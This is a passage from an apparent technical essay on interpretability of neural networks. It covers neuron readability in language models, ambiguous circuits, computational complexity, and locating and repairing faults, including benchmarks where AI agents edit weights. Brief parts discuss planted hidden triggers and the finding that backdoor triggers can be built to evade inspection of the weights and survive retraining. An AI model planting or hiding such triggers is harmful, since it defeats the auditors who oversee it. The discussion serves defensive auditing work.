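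A simplified example shows why the exponent matters. Suppose a network can have an error of 1 on half its outputs and 0 on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first option and 0.64 for the second, so ignoring half the outputs gives a lower loss. With fourth powers, the averages are 0.5 and 0.41, so spreading the error gives a lower loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all led to shared neurons, while an exponent of 2 produced the obvious solution. However, squared error doesn't always prevent sharing. Newgas used it, though with extra weight on the rarer cases, and still found that every neuron contributed to every AND.

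The network's method was also readable. Each input turns on five to seven neurons, its codeword, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. The output weights roughly reverse the input weights, so they recover each input from its codeword. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by taking the activity that one input produced and placing it on the codeword neurons of another. In every case, the network's strongest output was the one for the second input. They then rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers. The rebuilt network's error was 1.13 times that of the original, compared with about 28 times for the obvious solution.

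Randomly generated codewords did about as well once the researchers reduced the overlaps between them. The general scheme therefore has a short explanation, but the choice of neurons for a given input probably doesn't, so a reader has to look it up in the weights.

### Readable neurons in language models

Much of the recent evidence about individual neurons comes from Transformer language models, which contain MLP layers. The neurons in these layers respond to features of text instead of combinations of true/false inputs. Researchers had mostly given up on reading them directly and turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a layer's activity as a small number of active features from a long list. In 2026, several groups argued that this step may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that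 descriptions in terms of the model's own MLP neurons can be as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the broadest claim in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model as interpretable.

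Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and warns that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

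*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports firmer measurements on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model passes each word or word fragment through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a switched-off neuron with a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had the most influence on the model.

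*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic's research blog, November 2026), examines what a neuron adds to the model's output. It reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron acts like a logical OR, and its output does not reveal which condition was true.

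Shone and Dunlap also found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. In a companion post, *Part 2*, they detected harmful text using neurons chosen by their descriptions. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These studies tested what each neuron stands for more thoroughly than how the neurons combine. The number of neurons involved also makes their combination hard to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit on extra loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every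 neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read a formula with 286,000 terms, though a specific question may involve far fewer neurons.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection, about the text used to make and test the descriptions. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, where a description based on ordinary text may fail. The benefits office has the same problem. A neuron that fires for "unemployed or disabled" in residents' records could be computing "resident and (unemployed or disabled)", and only non-residents' records could show the difference.

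### Several readings of one network

The benefits example leaves two readings open because data is missing, but a network can have several logical readings even when all its weights are known and every input has been tested. For example, the two-unit XOR network outputs ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of true inputs. If P means that the first hidden unit is on and Q that the second is on, then P is the OR of the inputs and Q is their AND. The output can be read as "P AND NOT Q" or as "P XOR Q". These differ only when P is false and Q is true, which no input can cause.

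One way to decide between the readings is to force the first unit to 0 and the second to 1, which makes the output −2. With a threshold of ½, this counts as false, which agrees with "P AND NOT Q". But the network never enters this state in use, and it is debatable whether its behaviour there should count. A third reading drops the propositions and treats the first unit as a count of true inputs, from which the output subtracts 2 when both are true. This reading predicts the −2 exactly.

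Extra units create a different ambiguity. In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour when the rest is switched off. Suppose a network contains three copies of each of the two hidden units, each with a third of the original output weight, and counts any output above ¼ as true. Any one copy of the first unit together with any one copy of the second is enough, which gives nine two-unit circuits that use the same logic in different places. Including larger circuits, 34 of the 63 possible selections of units compute XOR. The ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the rule, but it matters to someone who wants to change it, because editing one copy leaves the others in place.

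Exhaustive searches of small trained networks have found that several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit can have several interpretations. Stricter tests replace an internal value with the one that another input would have produced, then check that the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. But different algorithms can pass such a test perfectly, and a single algorithm can match several parts of the same network.

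Interpretability methods can also produce convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, someone who compares 1,000 hidden units with 100 propositions and accepts any match that has a 5% chance of arising by luck should expect 5,000 false matches. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal tests, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The theorem about ANDs in random layers is a reason to expect this.

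Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives, such as a random network of the same size. They also argue that researchers need to know whether a question about a network has a unique answer before they try to estimate it. Some of the language-model studies already test against alternatives. Tigges and colleagues, for example, compare neurons with random directions in a layer's activity.

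One reply to the problem of competing readings is to give up on uniqueness and judge an explanation by whether it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. By that standard, "P AND NOT Q" and "P XOR Q" are equally good for anyone who only runs the network on real inputs. Another reply is to use stricter criteria, or to require an explanation to pass several different tests. Stricter tests help with the XOR network, where the forced state supports one formula over the other, but they can't distinguish between the nine identical pairs of units, because the pairs all have the same logic.

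### The cost of finding a circuit

Even when a smallest circuit exists, finding it can take too much computation. A network with 300 hidden units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible subsets of units. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many basic questions about circuits in MLPs are intractable in the worst case, even for methods cleverer than trying every subset, and that approximate answers are often intractable too.

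Explaining a single decision can also be hard, even if one ignores the hidden units. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values fix the output, whatever the other inputs are. Under the benefits rule, being resident and unemployed is a sufficient reason to approve someone who is also disabled. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares how hard it is to find the smallest such set for different kinds of model, and shows a sharp difference between a single unit and an MLP.

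Finding the fewest inputs that guarantee the output is easy for a single threshold unit, because we can add the largest weights first. If the weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 6 and all four inputs are true, 5 alone is too small, but 5 and 3 add up to 8, so those two inputs are enough even if the others become false. For an MLP, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most complexity theorists believe is harder than NP. The solver must find a set of inputs that guarantees the output for every possible setting of the rest, and even checking one proposed set can require an enormous search.

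These are worst-case results, and the networks that training produces may be much easier to read than the ones in the proofs. People have found short descriptions of both Newgas's circuit and the codeword network. Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a similar approach. It presents methods for finding circuits with provable guarantees and distinguishes several grades of minimal circuit. In a weak grade, removing any single unit changes the behaviour, which can be checked with one test per unit. Such a circuit may still contain useless units, because if two units cancel each other exactly, removing either one alone can break the network even though removing both is harmless. In a stronger grade, removing any group of units changes the behaviour. The strongest grade requires the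 smallest possible circuit, which may not be unique, as with the nine pairs of XOR units.

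## Finding and fixing an error in a trained network

Premise 5 requires people to find and fix a network's errors. To do this, they have to detect that an answer is wrong, find the cause in the weights, repair it, and prove that the repair broke nothing else. Someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For instance, retraining can remove an error without anyone learning what caused it.

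### One wrong weight in the XOR network

The two-unit XOR network outputs ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of true inputs. If the output weight −2 becomes −1, the output is 0, 1 and 1 for s = 0, 1 and 2, so the network computes OR and is wrong when both inputs are true.

Restoring the weight to −2 fixes that row, but so do other changes.

| Repaired network | Output at s = 0 | Output at s = 1 | Output at s = 2 | Numbers changed |
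|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(s) − ReLU(2s − 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| ReLU(s) − ReLU(3s − 4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.7 ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |

The error therefore fits two diagnoses equally well, unless someone knows which number changed: the second unit's output weight is too weak, or its incoming weights are. If the outputs must be exactly 0 and 1, changing the first unit alone cannot repair the network, so the fault must involve the second unit. But if any output of at least ½ counts as true, the last repair in the table also works, even though it changes only the first unit, which was working correctly.

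The first two repairs give the same output for every input, including fractions, but the third can give a different one. When both inputs are ⅔, the third gives 4/3 and the first two give ⅔, so the choice of repair matters if the inputs are sensor readings.

### The same error in a list of rules

A written rule list gives more help. Suppose a program uses the first of these rules that applies:

1. If A is true, answer "true".
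2. If B is true, answer "true".
3. Otherwise, answer "false".

This list also computes OR instead of XOR. When both inputs are true, the program can report that it used rule 1. Changing rule 1 to "if A is true and B is false" doesn't fix the error, because rule 2 then gives the same wrong answer. The programmer has to change both rules or add a new one at the top, "if both are true, answer 'false'".

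A wrong rule list can also be repaired in several ways, and a derivation does not show which rule is missing. The main advantage of rules is that their effects are easy to read. A reader can see, without running the program, that the new rule at the top can change the answer only when both inputs are true.

### How gradient descent spreads the blame

Gradient descent changes every weight with a nonzero gradient, whether or not that weight is faulty. Suppose someone trains the broken XOR network on one corrected example, with both inputs true and a target of 0. The network outputs 1, so target minus output is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step has these effects.

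| Number in the network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight of the first unit | 1 | 0.8 |
| Output weight of the second unit (the faulty one) | −1 | −1.1 |
| Both incoming weights of the first unit | 1 | 0.9 |
| Constant of the first unit | 0 | −0.1 |
| Both incoming weights of the second unit | 1 | 1.1 |
| Constant of the second unit | −1 | −0.9 |
| Constant of the output | 0 | −0.1 |

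All nine numbers change, and the largest change is to a weight that was already correct. On this example the first unit has the value 2 and the second has the value 1, so a small change to the first unit's output weight moves the output twice as far as the same change to the second's. The gradient measures how much changing each number would help, so it doesn't identify which number is wrong.

The step lowers the output on the corrected row, where both inputs are true, from 1 to −0.17. But it also lowers the output for a single true input from 1 to 0.32, so with a threshold of ½ the network now answers "false" on every row, gaining one correct answer and losing two. With a learning rate of 0.05, the same step gives 0.41 when both inputs are true and 0.66 when only one is, which is right on all four rows. Retraining can therefore fix an error without anyone locating the fault, but the other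 rows have to be checked to see whether it has.

### Errors that tests miss

Testing detects an error only if the test cases include an input that triggers it. If an error affects a share p of all inputs, a tester needs about 3/p random cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an error on one input in a million, that is about three million cases.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) avoids this problem by checking every legal input of some small tasks. In one task, a Transformer counts how often symbols occur in a short sequence. The model failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs, an accuracy of 99.99%. A tester would need about 24,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of finding a failure. The failures all involved symbols that occur six or seven times. Five models retrained on enriched data with different random seeds made no errors.

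A similar repair went wrong on a sorting task with 19,530 legal inputs. One retraining recipe corrected all five target inputs for every seed tested, but increased the total number of failures. Retesting only those five inputs would have missed the new failures.

### Scores that point to suspect weights

According to *PRUNE* (2025), faults are harder to locate in a network than in an ordinary program because people cannot read what the network's parts do. Several methods therefore score each weight by how likely it is to be at fault. *FairFLRep* (2025), which looks for the causes of unfair decisions, combines two such scores, the gradient of the error with respect to the weight and the weight's share of the influence on the unit it feeds. On the broken XOR network, simple versions of both scores are twice as high for the first unit's correct output weight as for the faulty one.

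Measurements on image classifiers also give reason for doubt. *RepTran* (2026) compares its own method with an earlier one, Arachne, and with random choices of weights. Arachne, which selected 11 weights to adjust, fixed somewhat more errors than a method that adjusted 11 random weights, but the number of correct answers the two methods broke did not differ statistically significantly. RepTran fixed the largest share of errors in all 18 comparisons, but it also broke many correct answers. Kim (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, also uses random search as a baseline, since a repair tool that cannot beat it has gained nothing from localisation.

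It is easier to trace an error to a large part of a network than to particular weights. An image classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into features, and a head, which turns the features into a category. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) examines 163 pictures that one classifier got wrong. CLIP, a second model that relates pictures to text, classified 145 of them correctly, so the researchers used it as a reference. They traced 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. An engineer could use this result to decide which half to retrain, but the method doesn't identify any weights, and it requires a second model that already gets the answers right.

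### Edits that work in the wrong place

To support a claim about where a network stores something, researchers have often edited that part of the network and checked that its behaviour changed. The last repair in the XOR table is a reason to doubt this argument, and experiments on language models give stronger reasons.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completes correctly, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They used causal tracing to estimate which layers hold each fact. This method adds noise to the subject's name, restores the original activity in a few layers, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. They then used ROME, which changes one weight matrix in an MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one.

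Edits did not work best in the layers that tracing picked out, so localisation did not show where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well in layers 4 to 9 even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere. Tracing may still be right about where a fact is stored, because an edit in one layer can override information from another.

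Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, went further by searching for the best possible edit at each location. An earlier study had made a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. With that study's editing method, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and almost as well as training the whole model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were just as effective.

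These results weaken the case for treating a successful edit as proof of localisation, but not the case for using edits to repair networks. Editing can also have side effects. Barez and colleagues report that ROME and its successor MEMIT substantially harmed models' general abilities, and that newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced this damage.

### Known flaws in networks trained on written rules

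*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, November 2026) tested premise 5 on networks similar to those in the argument from size. These small ReLU networks screened requests for radiotherapy plans and had to send a request to a physicist if any of four written conditions held. The main networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, with 433 weights and constants in total.

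They trained 18 networks with known flaws. In 12 of them, one condition never occurred alone in the training data, so the network could ignore it, as the benefits office's network could ignore residence. In three others, the training labels followed an outdated threshold. The last three had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of one input that was meant to switch one condition off.

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the written conditions and the weights but could not run code. It named the broken condition in 16 of the 18 networks and missed two of the triggers. It repaired all 16, typically by changing three numbers. Fourteen of these repairs introduced no errors on about 420,000 test requests, and the other two introduced 2 and 18.

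This is the best evidence so far that someone can find and fix a rule error by reading the weights, but the flaws were easy to see. An ignored condition leaves weak weights on its inputs, and a simple calculation found all 12 of those flaws without a language model. Another calculation found the shifted thresholds. Nusrat and Nusrat chose both calculations knowing what kind of flaw to look for, but the language model was not given that information.

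The language model was much less reliable at recognising a network with no errors. Of five such networks, it correctly said that two had no errors without being pressed, and said so of a third only tentatively, when forced to answer. It reached no conclusion about the fourth. In the fifth, it reported an error that did not exist, and its attempted repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

Some otherwise correct repairs, those with weights of 100,000 or more, failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that many systems use for speed. In most of these cases, the score overflowed and the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. A repair therefore has to pass its tests in the arithmetic that the finished system will use.

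### Larger networks and faults that hide each other

In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 42 networks with up to 230 million weights. Each network contained two or three planted faults, such as units in the wrong order. Correcting only one fault restored less than 20% of the lost performance. The agents could run Python code and had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, restored 80% of the lost performance on average and solved about 73% of the problems. No other model solved more than 35%.

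Faro and colleagues conclude that finding the faults is the easy part, because 13 of the 19 models did so in at least two thirds of their trials. But their criterion is generous. It counts any edit to a weight matrix that contains a fault as a success, and the faults were spread over so many layers that a random guess was often right. When GPT-6.2 Astra named a specific layer, that layer was faulty 85% of the time, compared with 60% expected by chance.

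Agents often corrected a fault and then undid the correction, and in 85% of these cases the correction had not improved the score. The benchmark's faults are designed to mask each other, so agents may do this less often with naturally occurring faults. Still, when a network has several faults, the score after each change is a poor guide to whether the change was right. More time helped a great deal. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon restored 25% of the lost performance in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours.

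Repairs are also much harder when the correct behaviour depends on data that the repairer doesn't have. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on repairing 138 networks. It succeeded in all 59 cases where the weights and the task description determined the answer, but in only 25 of the 79 that depended on unseen real data such as photographs. In the type of task with the most failures, it judged by eye how large a repair to make and never ran the repaired network. On 15 tasks with unseen photographs, chosen because GPT-6 Astra did badly on them, it passed one and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14.

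A successful edit does not show that the editor understood the fault. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), an agent raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. The paper warns that the agent may have found such edits through search rather than understanding. This matters to anyone who relies on the agent's account of what was wrong, but makes little difference to someone who only wants a better model.

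Some faults may also be impossible to repair within the limits set for the repair. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) included requests for impossible edits, which the agents it tested could not distinguish from difficult ones.

### Repairs with a guarantee

Some repair methods guarantee that the repaired network gives the right answer on every input in a stated list. Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced a widely applicable one in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). In the XOR network, for example, if only the output weights v₁ and v₂ can change, the hidden units keep their values, so each row of the truth table gives a linear equation. The rows with one true input require v₁ = 1, and the row with two requires 2v₁ + v₂ = 0. The only solution is v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −2, which are the original network's weights.

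If the user rounds the output at ½, the equations become the inequalities v₁ ≥ ½ and 2v₁ + v₂ < ½. Linear programming, a standard technique, can find the solution that changes the weights least in total. This solution lowers v₁ from 1 to just below 0.75 and leaves the faulty weight alone, so this method too can guarantee correct answers without correctly identifying the error.

Changing an earlier layer is harder because it can turn ReLU units on or off, and the output is then no longer a linear function of the change. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy determines which units are on, and the other calculates their values. Their method edits only the second copy, one layer at a time, so the output remains a linear function of the change. The repaired network is no longer an ordinary MLP and takes slightly more computation to run.

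The repair method also extends to whole regions of inputs. A ReLU network divides a region into pieces and is linear on each, so correct outputs at a piece's corners can guarantee correct outputs throughout it. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats repair of the final layer as a set of constraints, and requires the network to make the same decision for a given input and all inputs that count as similar to it.

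These guarantees cover only the specified inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur found little damage to other answers in their experiments, but did not prove that the damage would always be small. One could in principle specify all of the roughly one million rows in a truth table with 20 inputs, but the list would be too long with 50.

### What verification can prove, and its cost

Given a network and an exact specification, a complete formal verifier either proves that the network satisfies the specification on every allowed input or returns an input on which it fails. The specification can also be another network, so an engineer can check whether a repaired network agrees with the old one everywhere outside the region of the error.

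For a ReLU network, the verifier can use the same linear pieces. For example, it can compare the XOR repair ReLU(s) − ReLU(3s − 4) with the original network for all inputs between 0 and 1. Both networks depend only on s, and their slopes change only at s = 1 and s = 4/3. The largest difference must therefore occur at one of these points or at an end of the range, s = 0 or s = 2. Checking these four points shows that the networks differ by at most ⅔, at s = 4/3.

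The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. The 32 hidden units in Nusrat and Nusrat's main networks can be on or off in about 4.3 billion combinations, although a good verifier can exclude most of these without checking each one. Nusrat and Nusrat did not try verification, but they expect it to work better than a language model that reads the weights on networks this small.

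Unless P = NP, no verification method can be fast on every network. Ghoukasian and Kratsios's exact ReLU modules can turn any logical formula into a network of similar size that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. Proving that this network never outputs 1 also proves that no combination of inputs makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every problem in NP quickly.

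Checking an explicit logical formula is just as hard in the worst case, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer explicit logic. The more common obstacle for networks is the lack of an exact specification. Nobody can write down exactly which photographs show a cat, so a verifier has nothing to compare the network with. On Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's verification tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 that could be settled from the weights alone, but only 32 of the 57 that depended on unseen real data.

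### Fine-tuning a network built from a circuit

A network that MACCHIATO has compiled from a circuit avoids many of these problems at first, because an engineer can trace a wrong answer through its gates, as in a rule list. But Ghoukasian and Kratsios warn that after fine-tuning, the network's units may no longer correspond to gates.

In the XOR example, one training step is enough to cause this. The second unit starts as an exact AND, with the values 0 for one true input and 1 for two. After the step, which uses a learning rate of 0.05, these values are 0.1 and 1.15. The network still computes XOR after rounding, but the unit no longer computes AND exactly, and any proof that relied on it doing so needs redoing. It is safer to correct the circuit and compile it again.

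### When testing and retraining are enough

Defenders of the argument from size can reply that if tests reveal the errors and retraining removes them, it may not matter which weights were responsible.

Nusrat and Nusrat's results strongly support this reply. Testing all 21 main networks against the written conditions took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones. Retraining on 200,000 correctly labelled requests took about three seconds and repaired all 18 flawed networks in every run, including those with triggers that the language model had missed. It typically turned three correct decisions into wrong ones, and never more than 114. This approach was faster than reading the weights and covered more of the flaws.

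However, these tests had an unusual advantage, because a program could use the written conditions to label any request. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that a few lines of code implementing the conditions would screen the requests perfectly. When people have an exact rule for testing and retraining a network, they can usually run the rule itself, so this success is weak evidence that explicit logic is unnecessary.

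Without such a rule, testing and retraining work best when new labelled examples are plentiful and representative of the cases the network will handle, and when an occasional new error is tolerable. A system that sorts holiday photographs meets these conditions. If it confuses two breeds of dog, its owners can add more pictures of both, retrain it and compare its accuracy before and after, with little need to know which weights changed.

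The benefits office's records leave out non-residents. Reading the weights might reveal that residence has little or no influence on the network's output. Once somebody notices the problem, the office can label some applications from non-residents and retrain the network. But retraining doesn't show a rejected applicant which condition they failed to meet, which they may be entitled to know.

Localisation also helps when every change needs approval. Retraining on the networks' original schedule changed at least 432 of the 433 numbers in each radiotherapy network, while the language model typically changed three. The smaller edit is easier to review because a physicist can read three changes and see which condition they affect, but Nusrat and Nusrat would still test the repaired network from the beginning before using it on patients.

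Neither approach is enough against someone who deliberately hides a fault. Random tests rarely hit a narrow trigger, and cryptographers have shown how to build triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal. Retraining may suppress an unwanted behaviour without removing it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that safety training often leaves a language model's underlying abilities in place, and that later training on an unrelated task can bring them back out. Protection has to start earlier, with control over the training data and over who can change the weights.
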